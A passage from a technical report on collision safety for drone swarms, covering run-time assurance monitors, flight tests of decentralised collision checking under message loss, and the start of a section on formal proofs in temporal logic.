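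Five in 21,088 is about one run in 4,200, but an authority couldn't use that as a collision rate. The total combines easy and hard conditions, and most of the overlaps occurred in the largest swarms. The simulation is also two-dimensional, with perfect sensing of nearby drones and instant changes of velocity. A real drone would need a larger buffer to allow for sensing errors and braking, which would make empty cells more common at the same spacing.

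The simulated failures are also easier to handle than real ones. In Horaira's simulation, a destroyed drone vanishes and leaves more room for the rest. The boat that stalled off California in July 2025 stayed where it was, and another boat hit it. The filter would have little trouble with a failed drone that hovered in place, since its neighbours would sense it and keep to their own side. A drone that drifted, fell or flew on without its filter would immediately violate the proof's second condition.

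The study suggests that how often the filter has to fall back on a least bad move is a better measure of safety than the number of collisions. Horaira's software counts these fallbacks, and the jammed runs had thousands of them but only one or two steps of overlap. A developer could record the same count in flight tests and lower the permitted density until the count stays at zero.

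## Run-time monitors that override unproven software

Horaira's separation filter and the monitor in Costello and Adams's refuelling scheme override unsafe commands from other software. Engineers call this run-time assurance. Mission software may be too complex to prove safe, and its developers may change it every week, but a small program that can always override it may be simple enough to certify.

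### The parts of the system

The main industry standard for such systems is F3269, or in full ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). It describes five parts, which in a search drone might look like this:

- The complex function is software that nobody has certified, such as a neural network that plans the search.
- The input manager checks sensor readings and neighbours' reports before the other trusted parts use them.
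- The safety monitor compares the drone's state with limits that engineers set during design. It might calculate, for example, whether the drone can still stop before it reaches a neighbour.
- The switch passes on commands from either the complex function or the recovery function.
- The recovery function is a simple, trusted manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover.

Some designs replace the switch with a filter, such as a control barrier function.

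The designers also have to decide when the complex function gets control back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two approaches. An "unlatched" system returns control as soon as the danger has passed. If the mission software heads straight back towards the same neighbour, control can switch back and forth several times a second, which wears out actuators and interrupts other equipment. Engineers can prevent this by making the threshold for returning control stricter than the one for taking it away. A "latched" system stays in recovery until it meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed time or a person's approval. After link loss, nobody can give that approval, so a drone that required it would hover until its battery ran low.

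### When the monitor has to switch

The mission software may keep control only if recovery would still work after one more sampling interval plus the delay before the motors respond. The monitor can't act between samples, and the drone keeps moving in the meantime.

To apply this condition, Hobbs and colleagues' monitor predicts the aircraft's state after the next command, then checks whether the aircraft could recover from that state. It can look up the predicted state in a set of safe states that engineers calculated before the flight, which is quick, but the set is hard to calculate for a complicated aircraft. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the whole recovery and check that it ends in a state the aircraft can safely hold, such as a hover. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but its errors grow the further ahead it predicts.

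Suppose a drone is flying at speed *v* towards a neighbour that has stopped. Let *s* be the sampling interval plus the actuation delay, *A* the hardest the mission software could accelerate in that time, *a* the braking deceleration and *D* the distance the two must keep. The mission software may stay in control only while the distance *d* between them satisfies:

*d ≥ D + vs + ½As² + (v + As)²/2a*

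The table uses a speed of 15 metres per second, acceleration and deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a *D* of 5 metres.

| Time between checks | Flown before braking starts | Braking distance | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 3 m | 41 m | 49 m |
| 0.1 s | 5 m | 42 m | 52 m |
| 0.5 s | 11 m | 49 m | 65 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 58 m | 83 m |

Checking ten times a second instead of once allows the drone to get 31 metres closer. Checking a hundred times a second gains only another 3 metres, because by then the drone needs nearly all the remaining distance to brake. These figures assume the mission software does the worst possible thing between checks. If the monitor can detect that the software is commanding a constant speed, it can wait until 47 metres in the second case.

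Drones in a swarm often fly much closer together than this. If the monitor assumed that any neighbour might stop dead, it would constantly override the mission software in a line of drones 20 metres apart. It could instead assume that neighbours never slow down faster than a stated rate, which would let the drones fly closer together. That assumption fails if a neighbour hits something, or stalls as the boat off California did.

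### From Simplex to F3269

The idea began as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system was running. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture. In Simplex, a simple, well-tested controller takes over if a newer, higher-performing one misbehaves. Lui Sha described it in an aerospace setting in 2001 and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". By 2013, US Air Force researchers were calling the approach run-time assurance. A 2015 study considered monitors at several levels of control, from an aircraft's basic stability to mission planning for a whole fleet.

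ASTM published F3269 in 2017 and a second edition in 2021. The second edition covers monitors made up of several smaller ones, each of which can call for a different recovery. It is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible.

### What certification gains

Run-time assurance shifts the burden of proof from the complex function to the trusted monitor, switch and recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these trusted parts must meet the level of assurance the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a collision over a town would be catastrophic, they need the most demanding treatment under standards such as DO-178C, while the authority can treat the route planner as untrusted. The planner can even be a commercial product whose source code is unavailable.

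Run-time monitors would suit the Pentagon's plan to update drone software within hours, because a developer could retrain the planner overnight without repeating the work on the monitor. But the monitor's assumptions about the aircraft, such as its payload and braking, must still hold.

A run-time monitor can also reduce what an authority must require of the rest of the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German study of low-altitude cargo flights in which a monitor ends the flight if the aircraft crosses its geofence. Because this should keep the aircraft from reaching a populated area, its designers can argue that the whole operation is low-risk.

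A run-time monitor protects a drone only in conditions where the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. If a drone can brake reliably only in winds of up to 10 metres per second, the authority should forbid it to fly in stronger winds, even if the planner can handle them. A monitor also adds parts that can fail and gives attackers another target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

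The monitor also does not make the mission software perform well. The 2017 edition of F3269 treated repeated recoveries during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. An authority can ask for the number of recoveries per flight, as it can for Horaira's count of fallbacks.

### What still has to be proved

The trusted parts also have to work together. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, studied this with Plaidypvs, a NASA tool for computer-checked proofs about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They proved a general rule that reduces the safety of the whole system to four smaller claims:

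1. The aircraft starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or recovery would work.
2. Whatever the mission software does before the next check, the aircraft stays safe. If the monitor's condition has failed by then, recovery still works.
3. Once recovery begins, it keeps the aircraft safe for as long as it runs.
4. When recovery hands control back, the monitor's condition holds again.

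None of this requires knowing how the mission software works, but the team's examples do need limits on what that software can make the aircraft do, such as a maximum speed.

In one example, a drone meets an intruder head-on and moves sideways to avoid it. If *V* is the maximum speed of both aircraft, *τ* the time between checks and *A* the drone's sideways acceleration, the mission software may keep control while the gap is greater than:

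*D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))*

With a *D* of 5 metres, a *V* of 15 metres per second and an *A* of 3 metres per second squared, this is 63 metres if the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and 90 metres if it checks every second. The proof also requires *τ* to be less than √(2D/A), which is 1.8 seconds here. The model has no actuation delay, and a delay of 0.2 seconds would add 6 metres. It also assumes the intruder keeps flying straight, so it doesn't cover two drones that both dodge to the same side.

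The team used another rule to show that the drone can return to a state in which the mission software may resume. This result is weaker than the safety proof because it shows that the drone returns in at least one possible course of events, not in all of them.

A proof is useful only if the aircraft uses the formula that engineers proved. Another example by Slagel and colleagues, in which one drone follows another, shows how easily the two could differ. In the paper's printed formula, the switching distance gets shorter as the monitor checks less often, when it should get longer. Suppose the follower can be up to 5 metres per second faster than the leader, brakes at 3 metres per second squared and must stay 5 metres behind. With one check a second, the printed formula gives 7.7 metres, but the follower needs 14.2. This may be only a misprint. The team has published its proof files, so a developer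 should take the formula from those and test it at several sampling rates.

The monitor's program also has to carry out its rule correctly and on time. The German Aerospace Center has worked on this with RTLola, a language for writing monitors, and has used it with its uncrewed research aircraft. Engineers write each rule as an equation over streams of sensor readings. RTLola's tools check the equations for consistency, calculate in advance how much memory the monitor needs, and translate the equations into a circuit on a programmable chip. This would give an authority good evidence that the monitor can't run out of memory or slow down the flight computer. The authority would need separate evidence that the thresholds in the equations are right.

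### Auto GCAS

The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. It overrides the pilot, who takes the place of the complex function. The system continually predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored terrain map. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

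In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

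The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order was practical because, as one pilot told researchers, a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In 1995, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery.

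The 2016 recovery is strong evidence that an automatic override can work in a real emergency, though one recovery is not enough to estimate a success rate. Avoiding the ground is also easier than avoiding a swarm, because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Auto ACAS, a related system for avoiding other aircraft, has to evaluate nine manoeuvres.

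Auto GCAS also has interlocks, which block the recovery when it would do more harm than good, such as during landing or aerial refuelling. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a robot physically connected to another, where a sudden manoeuvre could damage both. The drone boat that capsized its towboat in June 2025 was connected in this way, and an interlock that detected the tow could have stopped the 80-metre rule from taking effect.

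### A hazard analysis of formation flight

A monitor can also fail because of how it exchanges information with the rest of the system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems before anyone builds the system. Analysts draw every controller and every signal between them. For each signal, they ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing, early, late, or too long or short. They then work out how each fault could occur and write requirements to prevent it.

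*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation behind a crewed leader. A filter keeps the two aircraft apart and inside the test range. A second monitor watches the aircraft's flight limits, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time. The test was hypothetical, so the paper has no flight results.

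Many of the problems it found had nothing to do with the neural network:

- The position and velocity in the leader's report might come from different moments, so the aircraft must sample them together.
- The filter might find the right answer too late, so it must finish its calculation well within each time step.
- Someone might switch the filter off and then on again when the aircraft are already too close. The controls must check for this and warn the crew first.
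- The leader's report might not arrive. The wingman must then alert people and follow a contingency plan, such as keeping its course, circling or flying to a distant point.

These are useful requirements for a swarm too, but the safety pilot is the last resort for many of the failures. If the filter produces no output, for example, control goes to the pilot. The analysis also covers only two aircraft, flying in daylight and good weather with no enemy interference. A swarm developer would have to find every requirement that ends with a person taking over and replace that person with something on the drone.

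### Tests on small multirotors

In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan tested a monitor on two 700-gram quadrotors. They gave both drones the same target position, which would normally have made them collide. A computer on each drone calculated the pair's reachable set for the next second, assuming that they began to recover. The recovery commands acted like springs that pushed the drones back to a safe spacing. If the original commands would have made that recovery impossible, the computer changed them as little as possible.

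The drones settled on either side of the target without colliding. The calculation usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds, which left plenty of time in a control loop running 100 times a second. This is good evidence that a drone can carry enough computing power for such a monitor.

It is much weaker evidence about safety outdoors. The drones flew in a single vertical plane, and motion-capture cameras supplied their positions. The reachable sets also allowed for almost no disturbance, at most 0.0000005 metres per second squared of horizontal acceleration. A light gust that pushed a drone at 0.1 metres per second squared would be 200,000 times that limit. The guarantee wouldn't have covered such a gust, though the drones may well have coped with it.

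The amount of computation also grows quickly as drones are added, because the computer checks every corner of a box around the reachable set. Two drones modelled in two dimensions have eight variables between them, so the box has 2⁸, or 256, corners. Modelled together in the same way, three drones would have 13 variables and 8,192 corners, and eight would have 38 variables and about 275 billion corners. Llanes and colleagues suggest that each extra drone could run its own version of the calculation, as long as the number of variables stays manageable. If each of eight drones considered its seven neighbours one at a time, it would check only 1,792 corners, but a manoeuvre that is safe with one neighbour could still cause a collision with another.

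*A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability* describes a later test by Llanes and Coogan, in which one quadrotor flew in a circle with a radius of half a metre and a spherical obstacle in its path. The monitor did not change the commands for about ten seconds, then steered the drone around the obstacle and stopped intervening at about 20 seconds. The user had entered the obstacle's position and size in a settings file, so the test shows that the avoidance software works when it has the right information, but not that a drone could obtain that information itself.

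### When the monitor has the wrong position

The monitor and the mission software often get their position from the same receiver. If that position is wrong, the mission software may steer towards a neighbour while the monitor calculates that there is plenty of room. Hobbs and colleagues identify this problem in their formation-flight analysis and propose that the safety pilot look out of the window.

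F3269 provides a check that doesn't need a pilot. The input manager can compare independent measurements with one another and with a model of how the aircraft moves. This would detect a 50-metre jump in the satellite position if the motion sensors recorded no such movement. A slow error is harder to detect. A false position that drifts by half a metre per second looks like the effect of a breeze, but the error reaches 30 metres after a minute. A separate source, such as a camera or a radio that measures the distance to each neighbour, would make the monitor more likely to detect the drift.

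The designers must also decide what the monitor does when it detects bad information. Auto GCAS won't start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, which makes sense because the pilot can still fly the aircraft. On a drone without a control link, the same rule would leave nothing to override the untrusted software, so the failure should itself trigger a recovery that doesn't depend on the bad information.

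### When recoveries conflict

A drone may need to recover from two dangers at once, such as when it is about to hit a neighbour and the only free space is beyond its geofence. Hobbs and colleagues describe a NASA design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft may cross another boundary as a result. A single system that considers all the dangers at once can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. F3269 requires the monitor to make one clear choice but does not prescribe how, and Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on the problem.

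Recoveries on different drones can also conflict. Suppose eight multicopters are flying in single file at 15 metres per second, 10 metres apart, and the first one brakes. Each drone behind needs 0.8 seconds to receive a report from the one ahead, complete its check and start braking. That delay closes the gap by 12 metres, so every pair could collide. To keep the 5-metre minimum from the earlier examples, the drones would have to fly at least 17 metres apart. They could fly closer if the first drone broadcast an alarm and they all braked together, but then their safety would depend on the inter-vehicle link.

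F3269 allows several run-time assurance systems to work side by side if they don't compete to send the same command. Drones easily meet that condition, since each controls only its own motors, but their recovery paths can still cross, which F3269 doesn't address directly.

Some published work covers monitors for groups. Slagel and colleagues cite a version of Simplex in which every member of a group has its own monitor and recovery. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers can run their own code on a swarm of small robots, uses barrier functions to prevent collisions without inspecting the code first. It is a convincing example of treating mission software as untrusted. However, its robots drive on a floor about 4 metres across, under motion-capture cameras, and can simply stop.

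### Aircraft that cannot stop

A fixed-wing aircraft can't end its recovery in a hover, so it usually circles until the danger has passed. In another example, Slagel and colleagues put a warning zone around the area where the mission software may fly. When the aircraft enters the zone, a trusted controller turns it back.

At 20 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, an aircraft turns with a radius of 71 metres. If it is heading straight for the boundary and takes 0.3 seconds to react, the zone must be at least 77 metres wide, plus room for wind and the time it takes to bank.

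Circling is less safe in formation. Two aircraft flying side by side 30 metres apart keep that spacing if they start the same turn at the same moment, even though their circles overlap. If one starts a second late, they come within 16 metres of each other once per circle, and if it starts two seconds late, within about 10 metres. Each aircraft's monitor could therefore choose a manoeuvre that is safe on its own but brings the two dangerously close. To prevent this, the aircraft need to start turning on a shared signal or circle at separate heights, and the monitors have to include that coordination in their switching condition.

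## Checking for collisions in flight when messages are lost

Monitors that coordinate with other drones depend on radio messages, and small radios lose many of them. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes outdoor flights of eight quadrotors running a decentralised collision check. Each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it expected, but the software detected all 140 collisions that the team tried to force.

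Outdoor tests like this are rare. The team surveyed 330 papers on multi-robot systems and swarms from the last five years of four robotics and control conferences. Only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent, about three papers, reported flying more than three drones outdoors. The survey leaves out journals and unpublished military trials, but it suggests that most published avoidance methods have never been tested with wind, satellite positioning error and a poor radio link at the same time.

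### How the check works

Each drone repeats these steps every half second:

1. It represents its present position and velocity as a small box, which allows for errors in the satellite measurements (1.5 metres for position).
2. It calculates its reachable set for the next four seconds, which is a larger box containing everywhere it expects to be in that time.
3. It broadcasts the box with the time it made the calculation.
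4. When a neighbour's box arrives, it discards the box if those four seconds have already passed.
5. Otherwise it tests whether the neighbour's box overlaps its own.
6. If they overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The second step uses a method called face-lifting, which pushes each face of the box outward at the fastest speed the drone could have in that direction. If a drone is moving at 2 metres per second and speeding up by 1 metre per second every second, it will travel 16 metres in four seconds. A single four-second time step has to use the final speed of 6 metres per second throughout, so the box extends 24 metres. Two time steps reduce this to 20 metres, and eight reduce it to 17. Any error makes the box too large, and smaller time steps reduce that error, which means fewer false alarms. The software therefore keeps halving the time step until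 it runs out of time.

The team allowed 5 milliseconds for the calculation. In the first phase of flights it took up to 16 milliseconds, because the software began another round whenever any time was left. For the second phase, the team made the software predict how long the next round would take, and the overrun almost disappeared.

### An example with two boxes

Suppose drones A and B are at the same height and flying straight at each other at 5 metres per second. Each knows its position to within 1.5 metres and its velocity to within 0.5 metres per second. A starts at 0 on an east–west line and B at 50 metres.

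| Time | A's box | B's box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −1.5 to 23.5 m | 26.5 to 51.5 m | 3 m between the boxes, so both fly on |
| 0.5 s | 1 to 26 m | 24 to 49 m | 2 m of overlap, so both brake |

The front of A's box at the start is at 1.5 + 4 × 5.5 = 23.5 metres. The boxes also have to overlap from north to south and in height, which they do here. If both messages arrive at once, the drones detect the conflict when they are 45 metres apart, 4.5 seconds before they would meet.

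Each box covers the whole four seconds, so the test ignores when a drone will be in each part of it. Two drones in single file, 20 metres apart at 10 metres per second, would set off the alarm constantly, because the follower's box reaches more than 40 metres ahead. The sides of the boxes also line up with a fixed grid. Two drones flying side by side 10 metres apart pass the test if they fly along the grid, but fail it if they fly diagonally at 10 metres per second, because each box is then about 28 metres wide in both directions. The method does allow tighter spacing than airliner systems do, as Phillips and colleagues argue, but it doesn't suit every formation.

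A more serious limitation is that the box assumes the drone will roughly continue its present motion. A hovering drone has a small box, but if it accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared, it could be 24 metres away after four seconds. The method comes from *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), and the original version has the same weakness. It looks two seconds ahead using the current control command, which the drone replaces every 200 milliseconds. The proof that the box contains every possible path therefore holds only until the command changes. Frequent new boxes make up for this, but lost messages interrupt these updates.

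### The flight tests

Each quadrotor carried a Raspberry Pi computer, a satellite receiver and a low-power mesh radio. In each test, the drones first tracked a target on the ground, flying at the same height on paths that did not conflict. The ground station then ordered them all to the same point at the same height, to simulate an error in the swarm's control software. The drones converged, detected overlapping boxes and braked.

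On average, the software detected each conflict 3.2 seconds before the collision would have happened. This is close to the maximum the settings allow, which is about 3.5 seconds because radio delay takes up about half a second of the four-second horizon. An authority would also want to know the shortest warning, because one late detection could destroy two drones.

The figure of 140 is also the total number of vehicle flights, which included six flights of the full eight-drone swarm. The team may therefore have counted one conflict per drone per flight, in which case a single command to the swarm would account for eight conflicts. That would affect how much statistical evidence the perfect record provides.

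The radio was by far the slowest part of the system. In the first phase, messages took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average and 0.97 seconds at worst. In the second phase, each drone's worst delay was between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds, so the most delayed box had only 1.2 of its four seconds left when it arrived. Messages took 1 to 3 milliseconds in the experiments by Tran and colleagues, who assumed every message would eventually arrive.

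The team estimated that the onboard computer could check boxes from nearly 4,000 drones every half second. By the same formula, the slower overlap tests of the second phase would reduce that to about 630. In either case, the radio network would fail at a much smaller swarm size than the computer would.

### Five tries at 40 per cent loss

Phillips and colleagues call their rate of message loss "dangerously high for any safety-critical system". Their remedy is to leave time for several tries. If each message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost, a drone sent five warnings has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of receiving at least one.

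This calculation covers one drone listening to one neighbour, whereas eight drones form 28 pairs. If every pair came into conflict once, the chance of at least one going undetected would be:

*1 − (1 − 0.4⁵)²⁸ = 25 per cent*

If both drones in each pair have to receive a warning, there are 56 chances to fail and the 25 per cent figure rises to 44 per cent. If a warning to either drone is enough, it falls to 0.3 per cent. Which case applies depends on the encounter, because if only one drone stops, it may still be in the other's path. To bring the 25 per cent down to 1 per cent, each drone would need nine tries instead of five. More frequent broadcasts would provide them but also add traffic to a network that is already losing messages.

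The forced conflicts were easier to detect than a conflict between two drones. When eight drones converge on one point, each has seven neighbours approaching, and a message from any of them makes it brake. Once all seven boxes overlap its own, the chance of missing every message in one round is 0.4⁷, or 0.16 per cent. The eight-drone flights are therefore weak evidence about two drones that meet on their own.

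All these figures assume that each loss is independent of the one before. Researchers often make this assumption when they test planning software. *DREAM* (2023), for example, tests a planner for robots in cluttered spaces in a simulation that drops each message with a fixed probability. Real losses tend to come in runs, because a drone that has flown behind a hill or turned its antenna away will probably still have a poor signal half a second later. In flight measurements from *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026), the data rate swung between almost zero and about 35 megabits per second, depending largely on whether the link between aircraft was available.

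*CC-OPI* (2026), a study of how drones divide up tasks, includes a simple model of runs of lost messages. Each link is either good or bad, and a bad link drops every message until it recovers, which takes five seconds on average. If *p* is the average loss rate and *q* is the chance that a lost message is followed by another loss, the chance of losing five messages in a row is *pq⁴*. The table uses this formula with 40 per cent loss and a message every half second.

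| Pattern of losses | *q* | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.4 | 1% |
| Outages averaging 2.5 seconds | 0.8 | 16% |
| Outages averaging 5 seconds | 0.9 | 26% |
| Outages much longer than the encounter | close to 1 | nearly 40% |

The average loss is the same in every row, so an authority cannot judge how safe the link is from a reception rate of 60 per cent alone. A developer should also report how long the outages last. Jamming is worse than any case in the table because it can block messages between all 28 pairs at once for as long as it continues.

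### The formula for the checking period

To fit five tries into the available time, the team derived a formula for how often to check. Let *H* be the horizon, *b* the broadcast delay and *P* the checking period. When the first box arrives, it has *H − b* seconds left. The other four tries take 4*P*, so the longest period that fits is:

*P = (H − b)/4*

The published formula, *(H + b)/4*, appears to have a sign error, because the preceding equation leads to a minus sign. The difference matters because, with the plus sign, a slower radio seems to allow less frequent checks.

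Even the corrected formula leaves no time for braking before the collision. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 16.7 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.7 seconds without braking. The last column also subtracts those 1.7 seconds.

| Broadcast delay | Published formula | Corrected | Corrected, with time to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 s (typical) | 1.11 s | 0.89 s | 0.47 s |
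| 0.97 s (worst in first phase) | 1.24 s | 0.76 s | 0.34 s |
| 2.77 s (worst in second phase) | 1.69 s | 0.31 s | No period is short enough |

The team checked every 0.5 seconds, a setting that came from simulation, so the error probably did no harm in these flights. With typical delays, 0.5 seconds is roughly right even after allowing for braking. But if several messages in a row took 2.77 seconds, only three tries would fit before the collision, and even the first would come too late for a drone at full speed to stop. A longer horizon would help, but it would also lengthen the boxes and cause more false alarms.

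### What a missing message should mean

When no box arrives from a neighbour, the software can report either that there is no conflict or that the drone's safety is unknown. Phillips and colleagues write that safety is "uncertain" if a message arrives too late. But their drones brake only when two boxes overlap, so a missing message has the same effect as a message reporting no conflict. In the published algorithm, the collision flag starts as false, and only a valid box can change it.

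The version by Tran and colleagues makes the uncertainty easier to track. Each successful check establishes how long the drone is safe from a given neighbour, such as 1.645 seconds in one of their logs. If no further message arrives within that time, the neighbour's status becomes unknown. The method doesn't specify what the drone should do then.

The simplest response is for a drone to brake after a certain number of messages go missing. The table shows how this would affect one drone with seven neighbours that each broadcast twice a second, if every message independently has a 40 per cent chance of being lost.

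| Response to silence | With 40% loss | If all messages stop |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | No false stops, but some conflicts go undetected | Every drone flies on unchecked |
| Brake after one missing message | All seven messages arrive in only 3% of rounds, so the drone hardly ever moves | Every drone brakes within about a second |
| Brake after five in a row | A false stop about every 12 seconds | Every drone brakes after about 2.5 seconds |
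| Brake after ten in a row | A false stop about every 19 minutes | Every drone brakes after about 5 seconds, in which two meeting head-on at 10 m/s each would close 100 metres |

No row works well at this level of loss. A fixed count also treats a neighbour 300 metres away the same as one 20 metres away, although the distant one could safely stay silent for much longer.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Book and Bradley (2026) solve this by letting the uncertainty about a neighbour's position grow while it is silent. Each drone predicts where the neighbour would be if it had kept its last reported velocity, and draws a sphere around that point with radius *½at²*, the error from unseen manoeuvres described earlier. Unlike the boxes in the flight tests, the sphere allows for any manoeuvre. A control barrier function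 keeps the drone outside the sphere. This affects the drone's path almost at once if the silent neighbour is nearby, but may never affect it if the neighbour is far away.

With an acceleration limit of 1.5 metres per second squared, the region's radius is 0.75 metres after one second, 3 metres after two and almost 19 metres after five. The five-second radius is larger than necessary, because the simulated drones can't exceed 2 metres per second and could stray only about 15 metres from the prediction. But any such region eventually fills the space between drones that fly close together. The software may then find no command that keeps the drone clear of every neighbour, and the proof of safety no longer applies.

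Their drones also send messages when a neighbour needs them instead of at fixed intervals. Each drone estimates how large its own sphere has become in the neighbour's software, and transmits if the sphere is large compared with the distance between them or if the two drones are converging. In 300 simulated runs with 8 to 16 pursuing drones, there were no collisions, and the drones sent 77.5 per cent fewer messages than with the fixed-interval and event-triggered schemes in the study.

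However, the simulated network delivered every message. A drone resets its estimate when it transmits, whether or not anyone receives the message, so after a loss the estimate would wrongly count the neighbour as up to date. In the eight-drone runs, each drone sent a given neighbour only one message every 3.3 seconds on average, which makes each loss more serious. On a radio that loses 40 per cent of messages, the drones would need acknowledgements or repeated messages, and much of the saving would disappear.

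Drones that exchange planned paths can also keep flying the last path they checked. In *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues, 2023), each drone announces a new path and waits for a set period while it checks the path against its neighbours' announcements. If it finds a conflict, it stays on its old path. Six drones flew this way at up to 5.8 metres per second over a mesh network with a maximum delay of 0.48 seconds. The guarantee against collisions requires the waiting period to be at least as long as the longest delay, which would have been 2.77 seconds on the radios of Phillips and colleagues. It also doesn't cover messages that never arrive. Kondo and colleagues say that another planner, AsyncBVC, remains safe when messages are lost but restricts the drones' paths more.

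For a military swarm, it is better to treat silence as "safety unknown", at least from neighbours close enough to matter. A region that grows with the silence is a better response than a fixed count, provided the drone starts a recovery manoeuvre before it runs out of safe commands. That manoeuvre should not depend on the radio, and could be a move to a height reserved for that drone, for example. The drawback is that an enemy who jams the inter-vehicle link can push the swarm apart or interrupt its mission. A force might accept more risk in combat to avoid this, but doing so would be hard to justify in peacetime training.

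### What the test left working

The outdoor flights tested a poor link between drones while everything else worked. Each drone had a second, longer-range radio for the ground station, and the ground station both caused and ended the conflicts. Without that radio, the drones would have braked correctly but then kept hovering, because the all-clear could not have reached them.

A swarm that has lost its control link would need a rule for releasing the drones. For example, the drone with the lowest number could calculate a box for its next leg, wait until that box was clear of all the others, and then leave while the rest hovered. The drones would have to exchange messages to follow this rule, so they would also need stored heights and departure times in case the link between them failed too.

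Satellite navigation supplied the drones' positions and set their clocks before the flight. A drone whose clock was a second slow would accept boxes for a second after they expired. Tran and colleagues guard against this by subtracting the largest possible clock errors from the time a box stays valid, but the outdoor version assumes all the clocks agree.

The drones also sent no false messages, and each ran an identical copy of the software the team had packaged. If a fault or an attack made a drone broadcast a box in the wrong place, it could hide a real conflict or make neighbouring drones stop for a false one.

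### Other flight tests

Other recent tests have had better radios, used no radios, or relied on a ground computer. In *SwarmNxt*, Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues (2026) flew six drones repeatedly across a small indoor arena for about two hours in total without a collision. The drones planned their own paths and sent them directly to each other, but the network lost only 0.2 per cent of messages. The drones also received their positions from a motion-capture system through a central computer, so they could not have flown without that computer.

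*Reference-Model-Guided Distributed MPC for UAV Swarm Formation Flying Under Switching Directed Graphs* (2026) describes real flights without any external positioning system. Each drone predicts its neighbours' movements from only their current relative positions and velocities, using a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a model of motion. This reduces the data the drones exchange, but the predictions still get worse when no messages arrive for a long time.

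*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes outdoor flights near Bordeaux in which ten drones flocked and reacted to an intruder. A central controller received their positions from a ground station and sent back their next targets. Like the MIT aircraft of 2006, this swarm would lose its coordination if it lost its control link.

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, flew five drones with no radio link between them and no satellite navigation. The drones tracked one another with laser scanners and reflective tape, and four of them followed a leader without knowing which drone it was. They flew one trial at each of five indoor and outdoor sites without a collision. This is good evidence that a small, slow group can stay together through complete jamming.

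The scanners could reliably detect a neighbour only within about 10 metres, but by the earlier formula for the smallest safe gap, two drones meeting head-on at 5 metres per second each need about 20 metres to stop. The scanners also see very little below the drone, so the group has to stay at similar heights and spreads out sideways as it grows. In simulations with 5-metre gaps between obstacles, the success rate fell from 97 per cent with four followers to 46 per cent with ten.

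In the largest relevant test, Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (*Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, 2023) flew 100 drones to random destinations across a circle 250 metres wide, in two layers 14 metres apart. Each drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination ten times a second and estimated where its neighbours had moved since their last message. No drones collided. A few times they came closer than the intended 3 metres, but never closer than 1.5 metres. Balázs and colleagues advise anyone repeating the test to use larger distances.

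Their rate of ten messages a second would also suit a lossy network, because five tries would take half a second instead of more than two seconds. That would help against brief, scattered losses but make little difference in a five-second outage.

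## Mathematical proof of a swarm design before flight

The 100 drones that Balázs and colleagues flew never collided, but a flight test covers only the encounters that occur during it. A mathematical proof can cover every encounter that is possible in a model of the swarm, including ones nobody has thought of. The model describes how the drones move, communicate and decide. Engineers then try to prove a statement about the model, called a property, such as "no two drones come within 5 metres". The proof also depends on assumptions, for example that every drone can brake at 3 metres per second squared and that no position report is more than a second old. If a report arrives two seconds late, the drones may still be safe, but the proof no longer applies.

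### Three properties in temporal logic

Engineers write these properties in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "at some moment from now on", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

| In plain words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
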